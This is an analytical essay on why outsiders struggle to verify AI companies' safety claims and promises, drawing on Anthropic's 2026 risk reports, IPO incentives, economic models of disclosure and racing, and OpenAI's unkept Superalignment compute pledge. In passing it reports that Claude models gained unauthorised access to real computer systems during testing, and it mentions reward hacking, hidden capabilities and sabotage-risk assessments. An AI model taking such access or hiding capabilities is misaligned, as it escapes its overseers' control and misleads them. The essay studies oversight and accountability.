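# Why AI Developers' Stated Intentions Are Hard to Verify

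## What AI companies claim and what would verify each claim

Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and a few other companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They are also the main source of information about what these models can do, how dangerous they are and what the developers intend to do about those dangers. Outsiders can test released products, but they normally cannot see training records, internal experiments or models that a company keeps for its own use. The companies also stand to gain or lose money and political favour depending on what people believe. Checking their claims is therefore a practical problem for governments, investors and the public.

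On 14 August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a *Risk Report* on its own systems. In it, the company rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February. Anthropic attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating to reflect its uncertainty.

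To check that rating, a reader would first need a definition of "low" precise enough to distinguish it from "very low". The reader would then need to check Anthropic's argument, which the company divides into eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (things a model can do but hides) and that its list of threats is sufficient. Checking each claim would require the test transcripts, training records, monitoring logs and incident files behind it. The reader would also need some reason, beyond the company's word, to believe that this evidence is complete.

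### The 2020 report on verifiable claims

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, April 2020) gave the problem its standard formulation when it asked how a developer could prove that it was behaving responsibly. Its 59 listed contributors came from OpenAI, Google, universities and think tanks. Companies had by then adopted many statements of ethical principle, but outsiders had no good way to tell whether conduct matched them. The paper observed that air passengers trust the technologies, laws and institutions around an aircraft manufacturer rather than its publicity about safety.

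Brundage and colleagues defined verifiable claims as falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can show to be more or less likely, a looser standard than mathematical proof. They borrowed a scheme from the nuclear, aviation and defence industries, in which a claim is an assertion about a system, evidence justifies the claim, and an explicit argument links the two. Anthropic's eight claims about misalignment, some with numbered sub-claims, have a similar structure. Brundage and colleagues also saw a competitive benefit in verifiable claims, because a developer that cannot tell whether its rivals are cutting corners has a motive to do the same.

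*Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 report, lists six sample claims that AI developers might make. Five are promises that begin with "we will", such as a promise not to sell systems intended to cause harm. Yet the report's ten recommendations, which include outside audits, tamper-evident records and precise measurement of computing power, mostly produce evidence about what a company has done or is doing. The report acknowledges in a footnote that not all important claims can be verified. Miles Brundage, its lead author, has since left OpenAI and co-founded an institute to promote audits of AI companies. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he traces that project back to the 2020 report.

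### The documents in which companies make their claims

Most of the statements worth checking appear in three types of document. One is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, safeguards and known problems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, for example, covers pre-release safety tests, tests for "reward hacking" (scoring well on a task in a way the task's designers did not want) and an assessment of misalignment.

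A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, includes rules for redactions and external review, an appendix on commitments related to competitors, and a changelog that starts in September 2023.

A risk report estimates the risk from a developer's models and supports the estimate with argument and evidence. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk of sabotage by the company's models as very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic now commits to publishing such a report every three to six months.

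Risk reports matter partly because of internal deployment, a company's use of its own models, often before or without public release. A system card comes with a release, so an unreleased model may not have one. The August report covers an unreleased system that Anthropic calls Model 2, somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest publicly named model at the time. The Next Web reports that Model 2 had not gone through the full set of pre-release tests. Other companies also use AI agents internally. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study by the outside evaluator METR, examined such agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

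### Four kinds of statement

**Facts about the present** are the easiest to settle in principle. They include how much computing power a training run used, which tests the company ran and whether the safeguards were on. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological-weapons help had not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic holds the configuration files, server logs and transcripts that would confirm or refute every part of that account, but even it had trouble establishing what had happened. According to The Next Web, one internal setting had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged traffic, so staff had to go back to the raw transcripts. They used a Claude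 model to search every message the contractors had sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to break the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

Companies often present a fact together with an interpretation of it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because of a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment. The third party's records are as relevant to checking that as Anthropic's are. But Anthropic had also written to Congress that such incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", an interpretation that no configuration file can establish. Anthropic later walked the letter back, according to a list of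 grievances by the critic Nathan Calvin, reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

**Capability claims** concern what a model can or cannot do. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, which the blogger thezvi calls a big jump in *Anthropic Risk Report*. To settle what the score means, outsiders would need the test questions, the grading rules, the transcripts and, above all, the model, so that they could rerun the test. For an unreleased model, the company holds all of these. The earlier Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, more than Mythos 5, so a gap of a few points on this test may not mean much.

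Claims that a model can't do something are harder to verify than claims that it can. One success shows that the model has the ability, but a failure shows only that it didn't succeed on that test with that amount of elicitation (testers' effort to get the model's best performance). Verification is harder still for Anthropic because its clearest tests have saturated, meaning that models already score too high for the tests to measure improvement.

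**Judgements of risk**, such as the August judgement of "low", cannot be reduced to a measurement, and experience does not settle them quickly. Suppose one analyst puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 5%. A year without catastrophe has a probability of 0.99 by the first estimate and 0.95 by the second, so it favours the first by a factor of about 1.04. Ten such years favour it by a factor of about 1.5, which would hardly move a determined pessimist, and the models will have changed many times by then.

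A reader with enough expertise and access can check whether the evidence supports the judgement. In May METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its rating of "very low" for the risk from AI systems automating research and development. By November METR had seen much more non-public material. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The two organisations therefore agreed on the overall level of risk but could still disagree about whether the models had crossed that threshold.

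**Stated intentions** are claims about what a company will do. Anthropic said in August that it had no plans to release Model 2. Its executives and board hold the minutes, budgets and product schedules that could show whether this was true at the time. Those records could not show that Model 2 will stay unreleased.

### Why intentions are the hardest to verify

A company that states an intention is claiming both that it is sincere and that it will act accordingly. Its sincerity is a present fact, though a well-hidden one. Outsiders care about its future conduct, which nothing that exists today can settle, so even an auditor with full access to the company could only forecast it.

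The forecast is also about an organisation, which lacks the settled character a person may have. Staff leave, boards turn over and new investors bring their own expectations. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, raising more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). Its managers now answer to owners who were not there when they stated their intentions for the private company. This need not make the managers' conduct worse, but it makes their earlier statements a weaker guide to it.

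Developers may also drop plans they stated sincerely. When Anthropic rewrote its safety framework in 2026, it abandoned earlier unilateral commitments to slow or stop development if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, defends the change as necessary flexibility. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy is now a plan rather than a set of commitments. Anthropic can change it at any time, he argues, so everything depends on trust. Both can be right, since flexibility is useful in such a fast-moving field but also stops outsiders from relying on the text.

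A developer that intends to act safely may still be unable to. Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to the Associated Press article *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026).

The closest thing to evidence of a company's intentions is a past decision that put it at a disadvantage. Amodei, in a reply to Calvin that thezvi reprints, says that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks, and that it probably gave up much of a several-month lead by waiting. This is better evidence than a promise, but it is still the company's own account of what it gave up, and it is relevant to the next decision only if the two are similar. Daniela Amodei,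 introducing Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), writes of the company's progress that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith".

### Five ways a statement can turn out untrue

A company's statement that proves wrong is often not a lie, though critics tend to call it one. The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for one kind of failure may do nothing about another.

| Failure | What the speaker believed at the time | What helps |
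|---|---|---|
| Lying | The statement was false | Witnesses who can speak safely; penalties |
| Selective truth | Each sentence was true, though the whole gave too favourable a picture | Someone who can read the full record and point to what is missing |
| Self-deception | The statement was true, a belief that happened to be convenient | Judges with no stake; criteria that the company sets before results arrive |
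| Honest error | The statement was true, after an incomplete search | More inspection, better logs, and room to publish corrections |
| Change of mind | The statement was true, and at that moment it was | Commitments that outsiders can enforce; notice before a change |

The gap in the biological filters looks like an honest error. In its February report, Anthropic rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons "very low" while the gap was still open, because it had not considered the human feedback platforms as a source of risk. In August it corrected the rating to "low" and warned that similar problems it did not know about had become more likely. A heavier penalty for lying would not have helped Anthropic find the gap, and might have made it slower to disclose it. But whether the error was honest depends on when Anthropic learned of the gap, and the public has only Anthropic's account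 of that.

The same August document contains a milder case, close to selective truth. Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it review the draft section on misalignment. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that the review found no statement that seemed knowingly false. The review did describe one passage as "more reassuring than the full record supports", because a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly. A 24-minute review by the company's own product is poor evidence that nobody lied. The criticisms deserve more weight, because Anthropic published them and called them fair. It said two of them would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time.

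Self-deception is the failure outsiders are least able to detect, because people who have talked themselves into a belief will report it sincerely. According to the model's review, senior people at Anthropic argued both for and against the decision to raise the misalignment rating. Such open disagreement gives some protection against collective wishful thinking, but everyone involved worked for the same firm.

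### Legitimate secrecy

AI companies have good reasons not to publish everything that would help outsiders verify their claims. Some information would help attackers. Anthropic disclosed in August that before April 2026 a hostile person could probably have got a job with one of its contractors and gained access to models without the biological filters. Announcing this while the gap was open would have shown attackers how to exploit it. Details of how a company guards its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or monitors for misuse raise the same problem. Other information is a trade secret. Training methods cost a great deal to develop, and a rival could copy them for free if they were published.

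Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that transparency alone cannot tell the public how much to trust a developer, because many details that bear on safety are legitimately confidential and would need experts to interpret them even if they were published. They propose audits, in which outsiders examine non-public information and publish their conclusions.

Even when a company has a good reason for secrecy, the public may be unable to check its claims. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let the evaluators see extensive internal data on how much AI speeds up the company's research, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is what someone worried about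 a race between developers should want. But a company with something embarrassing to hide could give the same reason, and the public could not tell the difference.

A report published without redactions can still be incomplete. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. However, the reviewers' only source was Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report. Asking someone else to judge the redactions is more useful. For its 2025 pilot, Anthropic showed all the redacted text to an internal review team and to METR, and invited both to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025). In the November assessment, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can tell from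 the table roughly how much of the evidence is missing, though they cannot evaluate what Anthropic withheld.

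## Why a company may misstate its own work

When a company withholds part of its evidence, readers have to decide how far to trust the conclusions it publishes. That depends partly on what the company would gain if readers believed something untrue, which differs by audience.

| Audience | What pays the company | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Investors, and recruits who receive shares | Overstating capability | A higher share price and easier hiring |
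| Regulators, insurers and courts | Understating danger | Fewer restrictions, lower premiums, weaker lawsuits |
| Rivals | Silence | Competitors can't copy what they haven't heard of |
| Lawmakers writing rules for the whole industry | Overstating danger, if the rules would weigh more on competitors | A stronger market position |

A public statement reaches all of these audiences at once, which limits how far a company can tailor it. The capabilities that make a model valuable also often make it dangerous. A model that finds security flaws in software is useful to software firms and criminals for the same reason, so its developer can't easily tell investors that it is strong and regulators that it is weak. But the developer can tell both that the model is strong and its safeguards are good. Customers will soon test the first claim, but much of the evidence for the second stays inside the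 company. Claims about safeguards therefore probably deserve more suspicion than claims about capability.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) argues that the people best placed to monitor the risks of commercial AI have "economic and reputational incentives to underplay them". It also points out that releasing usage logs could expose a company to lawsuits. In its survey of 9,439 papers on generative AI, only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes topics such as persuasion, medicine, finance and misinformation. The figure for universities was only 6%, so commercial motives can't explain much of the neglect.

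A company may also overstate the danger of its work, which is the least obvious item in the table. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) describes a cynical interpretation in which industry leaders exaggerate the risks so that regulators will rely on them for guidance. Some people in Silicon Valley say much the same about Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who replied that his concerns are genuine (CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*). A motive to exaggerate doesn't show that someone is exaggerating, since a person who sincerely feared the technology would also ask for rules.

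### The stock-market flotations of 2026

Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading at about $97, 17% above the offer price, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Amodei and his six co-founders own about 10% of the company, a stake worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, so each 1% rise in the share price adds about $1.5 billion to its value. Thousands of other people, from researchers to administrative staff, stand to become millionaires on paper, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

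The company also needs outsiders to keep believing in its growth. It has committed nearly $900 billion to computing power (The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026)). Its 2025 revenue was nearly $4.6 billion, and it had an operating loss of $8 billion (Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026)).

These sums show a motive to overstate, but not that anyone did. One episode before the listing suggests that Anthropic gave investors some unwelcome figures. In early October, prospective buyers thought a valuation of up to $2 trillion was fair. They lowered that to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances later that month, The Paypers reports.

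OpenAI filed a confidential prospectus in June but has not listed. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in September that 2026 would be an "ill-advised moment", given the work needed on safety, as Ma (2026) reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*. That may well be his reason, but it is weak evidence of OpenAI's priorities because the company had little to lose by waiting. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March, and in June it said that some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company. In August its finance chief told staff that it would be public in 2027, though she left open an earlier date (Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an 'ill-advised moment' for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026)). SpaceX, a competitor in AI, had already raised about $75 billion from its own listing in June, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading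 after biggest IPO* (2026).

A company has less incentive to understate danger in a prospectus. American companies have to tell prospective shareholders about the risks, and shareholders who lose money can sue over a risk the company left out. Anthropic gave 93 of the 335 pages of its public filing to risk factors, while SpaceX gave 38 of more than 250 (Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). Anthropic's list includes "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

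The website The State of AI argued before the filing that Anthropic had been able to discuss existential risk with unusually few consequences, and that it would now have to do so in a document its officers and directors sign. The argument is half right, because signing gives them a strong reason to include known risks but little reason to leave out doubtful ones. The length of the list is therefore poor evidence of how likely Anthropic considers any risk on it. The list also doesn't contradict the company's August rating of "low", because that rating is a judgement of likelihood and a risk factor only names a possibility.

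### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener can't check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much such a statement can convey when speaker and listener want somewhat different things. In its model, a well-informed speaker sends a message to a listener, whose response affects them both.

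Suppose the sender is an AI company and the receiver is a regulator. The danger from the company's AI model is a number between 0 and 1. The company knows this number, but to the regulator every value is equally likely. The regulator chooses how strictly to treat the company. The company wants the strictness to equal the danger, and the regulator wants it to be 0.1 higher than the danger. Each is worse off the further the strictness is from what it wants.

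Suppose the regulator believed any figure it heard. A company with a danger of 0.5 would report 0.4, the regulator would add 0.1 to set the strictness, and the company would get the 0.5 it wanted. Every company has the same reason to understate its danger. The regulator can't solve this by adding another 0.1, because a company that expects the correction will understate by more. The regulator therefore can't trust exact figures.

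Companies can have reason to report truthfully when the categories are broad. Suppose a company says "low" when the danger is below 0.7 and "high" when it is above. If the regulator hears "low", the average danger in that range is 0.35, and it sets a strictness of 0.45. If it hears "high", it sets 0.95. A company whose danger is exactly 0.7 doesn't care which word it uses, because both levels are 0.25 away from its ideal of 0.7. Companies below the boundary prefer 0.45 and those above it prefer 0.95, so they all tell the truth, although "low" covers 70% of the range.

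Lecture slides from Columbia University show that, in this case, each category is shorter than the one below it by four times the gap between the two ideals. The scale has room for five words when the gap is 0.02, two when it is 0.1, and only one when it is 0.25 or more. With only one word, the company says the same thing whatever the danger, so the regulator learns nothing. Crawford and Sobel showed that communication in their model always divides the range into categories, and that, under some further assumptions, it becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences become more similar. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare explains that a sender who shares the receiver's interests can reveal everything, while one whose gain is always the receiver's loss can reveal nothing.

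If a company's interests differ much from the reader's, a finer rating scale doesn't make its word more informative. The evidence behind the rating therefore has to support the distinction between "low" and "very low" in Anthropic's reports. Anthropic does publish evidence, so its reports offer more than its word, but a reader who looks only at the rating is relying on that word alone.

### How far one word should move a reader

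Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that risk is high. The company would say "low" 98% of the time if the risk were low, and 70% of the time if it were high. Hearing the company say "low" should then reduce the reader's estimate only from 10% to about 7%.

Imagine 1,000 companies in this position. The risk is high at 100 of them, and 70 of those say "low". The risk is low at the other 900, and 882 of those say "low". So 952 companies say "low", and the risk is high at 70 of them. Hearing "low" therefore reduces the reader's estimate of the chance that the risk is high only from 10% to about 7.4%.

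If an outside check cut the chance that a high-risk company says "low" from 0.7 to 0.1, 892 companies would say "low" and the risk would be high at only 10 of them, or about 1.1%. The same statement would carry more weight because a company with bad news would be much less likely to be able to make it.

The 0.7 includes honest errors and self-deception as well as lies, so a check that only deters lying may leave the figure well above 0.1.

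An admission of high risk is stronger evidence than a reassurance. Without the check, 30 of the high-risk companies and 18 of the low-risk ones say "high", so a reader who hears "high" should raise their estimate that the company is high-risk from 10% to about 63%. This assumes low-risk companies have no reason to exaggerate. If 20% of them said "high" in the hope of rules that burden their rivals, the same admission would raise the estimate only to about 14%. Whether companies gain by overstating danger therefore matters even to a reader who mostly worries that they understate it.

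### When silence is bad news

In cheap-talk models, anyone can lie freely. In 1981 Grossman and Milgrom separately studied the opposite case, in which a company can withhold information but can't lie about it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats the two cases as the ends of a range, and most real statements fall between them.

Suppose ten companies each have a different danger score from 1 to 10. Each may publish its score, which readers can verify, or stay silent. If all ten were silent, readers would assume the average, 5.5. The companies with scores from 1 to 5 would rather have their true scores known, so they publish. The remaining scores now average 8, so companies 6 and 7 publish as well. That leaves an average of 9, so company 8 publishes, and then company 9 does. Readers can then infer company 10's score even if it stays silent.

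Readers cannot always assume that a company left something out of a system card because it was bad news. If they could, disclosure laws would be unnecessary. The assumption fails under several conditions, most of which hold for AI companies.

Publishing may also harm a company. Suppose that disclosure reveals trade secrets, which harms each company as much as seeming 1.75 points more dangerous. The process then stops early: companies 7 to 10 all stay silent, and readers assume 8.5 for each of them, which hurts company 7 and helps company 10. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, list some less obvious drawbacks. Safety research can make models more capable, so publishing it may help competitors or foreign governments. A company may also not want to do the work of writing a paper. Delaney, Guest and Williams counted 80 relevant papers from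 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. None was about controlling models that the developer doesn't trust, but the companies may have done such work without publishing it.

A company may also have nothing to publish because it never ran the test. Suppose readers know that half of all companies never ran it. They then can't tell whether a silent company is hiding a bad score or has none. In the ten-company example, companies 7 to 10 now hide their results, and readers assign about 6.4 to every silent company. Company 10 does far better than it would if everyone had to test. A company's lawyers may also prefer that it not run the test if a court could later obtain the results.

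Readers also have to notice what a company leaves out. Someone who reads a long system card may not know which tests a careful developer would have run, and so won't notice if one is missing. Finally, the argument only works if readers can verify what a company does publish. Otherwise company 10 can publish a 3, and the situation is cheap talk again.

### The race between developers

A company may also keep quiet because of what its rivals would do with the information. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

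Suppose two teams care only about winning without a disaster, and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows either capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5. A team that adds 0.01 to its safety level gains 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, because it wins half the time. But it also becomes 0.01 less likely to win, and since a win is worth 0.5 to it, it loses the same 0.005. It therefore has no reason to raise or lower its safety level, and the probability of disaster is 50%.

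When both capabilities are public, the leader can choose only as much safety as its lead, because the team that is behind would rather win with hardly any safety than lose. If the capabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.2. The average gap between two such random capabilities is one third, so average safety falls to one third and the probability of disaster rises to about 67%.

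In the general model, too, danger rises as teams learn more about each other, which *Racing to the precipice* calls surprising in its abstract. More teams and more enmity between them can also increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. However, information increases danger only on average. In a quarter of the two-team races, the lead is greater than 0.5, and the leader then chooses more safety than it would have without that information.

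If the model is roughly right, a developer that worries about a race has a respectable reason to hide its progress. Boasting to investors can harm everyone, because rivals also hear the boast and may cut their own precautions to catch up, whether or not it is true. But the result concerns only knowledge of capabilities, so it gives no reason to hide precautions. Disclosing those may reassure rivals that they needn't cut their own. An outside evaluator could in principle examine both capabilities and precautions, and publish only its findings about the precautions.

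The model is very simple. It has no regulators, customers or employees, and it treats safety only as delay. But some safety work also makes products better. Delaney and colleagues note that training on human feedback, which researchers first developed as a safety technique, also makes models more helpful.

### How often large companies misreport

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated how often large American companies act on a motive to mislead in their financial statements. Because undetected frauds can't be counted directly, they used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron and about a fifth of large listed companies in the United States.

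After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and short-sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) scrutinized them closely. The three economists compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, counting frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. They assumed that fraud had been equally common in both groups and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of it at the Andersen clients. Under those assumptions, the rate of exposure at the other companies divided by the rate at the Andersen clients gives the share of fraud that comes to light in normal times.

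An estimated 33% of corporate frauds come to light, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4% of large companies were committing securities frauds that were later detected. Dividing that rate by 0.33 gives an estimated true rate of about 10%, with an interval from 7% to 14%. For accounting violations other than clerical errors, the detected rate was 13.5%, and the same calculation gives 41%.

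The assumption that the two groups were alike is fairly well supported. On eight measures of fraud, Andersen's clients had looked no worse than other companies beforehand, and in 2004 to 2006, after the special scrutiny, the two groups showed no significant difference. The assumption that the scrutiny exposed every fraud is probably false, which would make the true rate of fraud higher than 10%. A more serious limitation is that Dyck and colleagues measured alleged fraud, and because the companies settled these cases before a verdict, no court established intent.

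The 10% can't replace the 0.7 in the earlier example. The 10% is the share of all companies, including those with nothing to hide, that commit fraud in a year. The 0.7 is the probability that a company with bad news conceals or misses it, which the study doesn't estimate. The detection rate is easier to apply here. If a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a company is committing fraud, and only a third of frauds come out, hearing of no scandal should lower that estimate only to about 7%.

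It is hard to say whether AI companies' safety claims are more or less reliable than financial accounts. Accounts are subject to detailed rules, compulsory audits and fines, and companies still misstate them fairly often. Safety claims have been subject to much less of all three, which probably leaves more room for error and deceit. But a false safety claim in a technical appendix usually affects the share price less directly than a false revenue figure, so companies may be less tempted to make one.

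### The tobacco precedent

Critics of AI companies often compare them with the tobacco industry, which for decades paid for research to cast doubt on the harms of smoking. Lawsuits later made public millions of the industry's internal documents, including a 1969 memo from Brown & Williamson, a subsidiary of British American Tobacco, that described doubt as the company's product. S. J. Green headed research at British American Tobacco in the 1960s and 1970s, when it was concealing evidence of the dangers. In a passage that Hiscott reprints, he later wrote that a demand for scientific proof was a formula for delay and "usually the first reaction of the guilty".

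The precedent shows that an industry can keep up a false public position for many years while its own researchers know better. It can do this with few outright lies, largely by paying for some studies and asking for more proof.

The analogy with tobacco companies is weak in two places. Doctors and statisticians could study smokers without the companies' help, because the harm was widespread and already happening. The worst harms that people fear from AI haven't happened, and most of the relevant evidence is inside the companies, which would make concealment easier. But AI companies' public position is also quite different. The State of AI reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote publicly in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the decade above 10%, and he was still working there. The equivalent for a cigarette company would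 have been to make its own scientists' worst estimates public. If AI companies are misleading people, it is more likely to be about particular systems and safeguards than about whether the technology can be dangerous at all.

### Reasons to tell the truth

Customers are the best check on exaggerated claims about capability. A software firm that tries a new model on its own code will know within days whether it is as good as the developer claimed. In 2025 Anthropic got nearly a quarter of its revenue from two customers that had no long-term contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times, so disappointing even one of them would have been expensive. This check doesn't work for models that a company doesn't release, and it works badly for rare dangers, because a customer could use a model every day for a year without seeing a failure that happens once in a billion conversations.

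A reputation for safety helps a company hire and sell, as Delaney and colleagues point out, and a large accident would damage that reputation. This gives companies a real reason to do safety work and to avoid being caught in a falsehood. But this incentive protects the public less when falsehoods are seldom discovered, and a company benefits from a reputation for safety whether or not it deserves one. Legal liability has a similar limit. Anthropic's shareholders can now sue over misleading statements, but they first have to learn that a statement was misleading.

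The companies' founding aims also matter, since reducing large-scale risks from AI was an important motive for starting Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. Delaney and colleagues left such values out of their analysis because it was unclear how the values would affect particular decisions, and because companies may become more profit-driven as more money is at stake. Anthropic has given its aim some legal form as a public benefit corporation, which has to balance its shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's benefit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this commitment could have a financial cost, because it could lead some investors to value the shares less.

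Staff who joined for the mission may be the strongest restraint, since they see the internal evidence and can object, resign or speak out. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned and said publicly that the company was acting irresponsibly (Financial Express). Now that the company has gone public, many of the colleagues who stayed own shares whose price would probably fall if they said the same, although selling those shares could also give them enough money to leave.

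## Promises about future conduct and how they changed

An honest company can make a promise that it will later have good reason to break. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The plan that looks best when someone announces it no longer looks best when they have to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott gave the classic account in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build flood defences there. But once people have built houses there, the government will want to protect them, and anyone who foresees this can ignore the announcement.

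Suppose an AI company promises to stop training if a model becomes dangerous before the safeguards are ready. The promise wins it recruits and political goodwill worth $1.5 billion. When the time comes, a pause will cost $0.5 billion if the company is well ahead and $3 billion if a rival has caught up. The company estimates a 20% chance that a rival will catch up. The expected cost is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = $1 billion, less than the $1.5 billion benefit, so the promise is worth making even if the company intends to keep it whatever happens.

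Then a rival catches up. The company has already received its $1.5 billion. Pausing would cost $3 billion, while breaking the promise would cost perhaps $1.2 billion in lost trust, so it breaks the promise. It didn't lie when it made the promise, and it has learned nothing since that it hadn't allowed for. Outsiders who can make the same calculation will rely on the promise only while the company is ahead, and will give it less goodwill from the start. The company would therefore do better if it could bind itself, for example with a penalty that raised the cost of breach above $3 billion, or if a law made its rivals pause too.

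This suggests a rough test for real cases. If a company drops a promise for a reason it could have foreseen when making the promise, time inconsistency is a likely explanation. If it drops the promise because it learned something it could not have foreseen, it may just have changed its mind.

### OpenAI's 20%

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute [computing power] we've secured to date to this effort". The post also advertised jobs, so the pledge could attract researchers immediately, while OpenAI would provide the compute over four years.

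OpenAI dissolved the team the following May, after both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cited about six people who knew the team's work and said that it never got anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. These sources were anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their shares, but Leike wrote under his own name that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly thanked Leike and described an approach to safety that relied more on testing the models under development.

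Time inconsistency fits this record, since the promise attracted recruits before it had to be kept. But some sources gave a more personal explanation. They said that Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, and that after Altman returned, the team had nobody influential enough to argue for its share. Another source said the shortages had existed from the start.

It is hard to say whether OpenAI broke its pledge, because the pledge doesn't make clear what the 20% is a percentage of. Suppose that in July 2023 OpenAI had contracts for 100 units of compute over the next four years. If the 20% applies only to those contracts, the pledge comes to 20 units, or 5 a year if spread evenly. If new contracts then raised OpenAI's usage to 500 units in the fourth year, those 5 would be 1% of the total. The South China Morning Post described the pledge as 20% of the compute OpenAI "has secured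 over the next four years", which a reader could take to include later purchases. On that reading, the pledge would come to 100 units in the fourth year, 20 times as much.

The timing was also unclear, as one of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether to expect equal yearly amounts or 1% to 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. The second schedule would have given OpenAI until July 2027 to comply. It was also unclear who should receive the compute, because OpenAI had written that it expected "many teams to contribute". daily.dev's summary of a New Yorker investigation, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, puts the team's share at 1% to 2%, again without giving the denominator.

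The witnesses' accounts make it very likely that OpenAI didn't do what most readers in 2023 thought it had promised. Even if OpenAI published all its records, it could still argue that it hadn't broken the pledge as worded.

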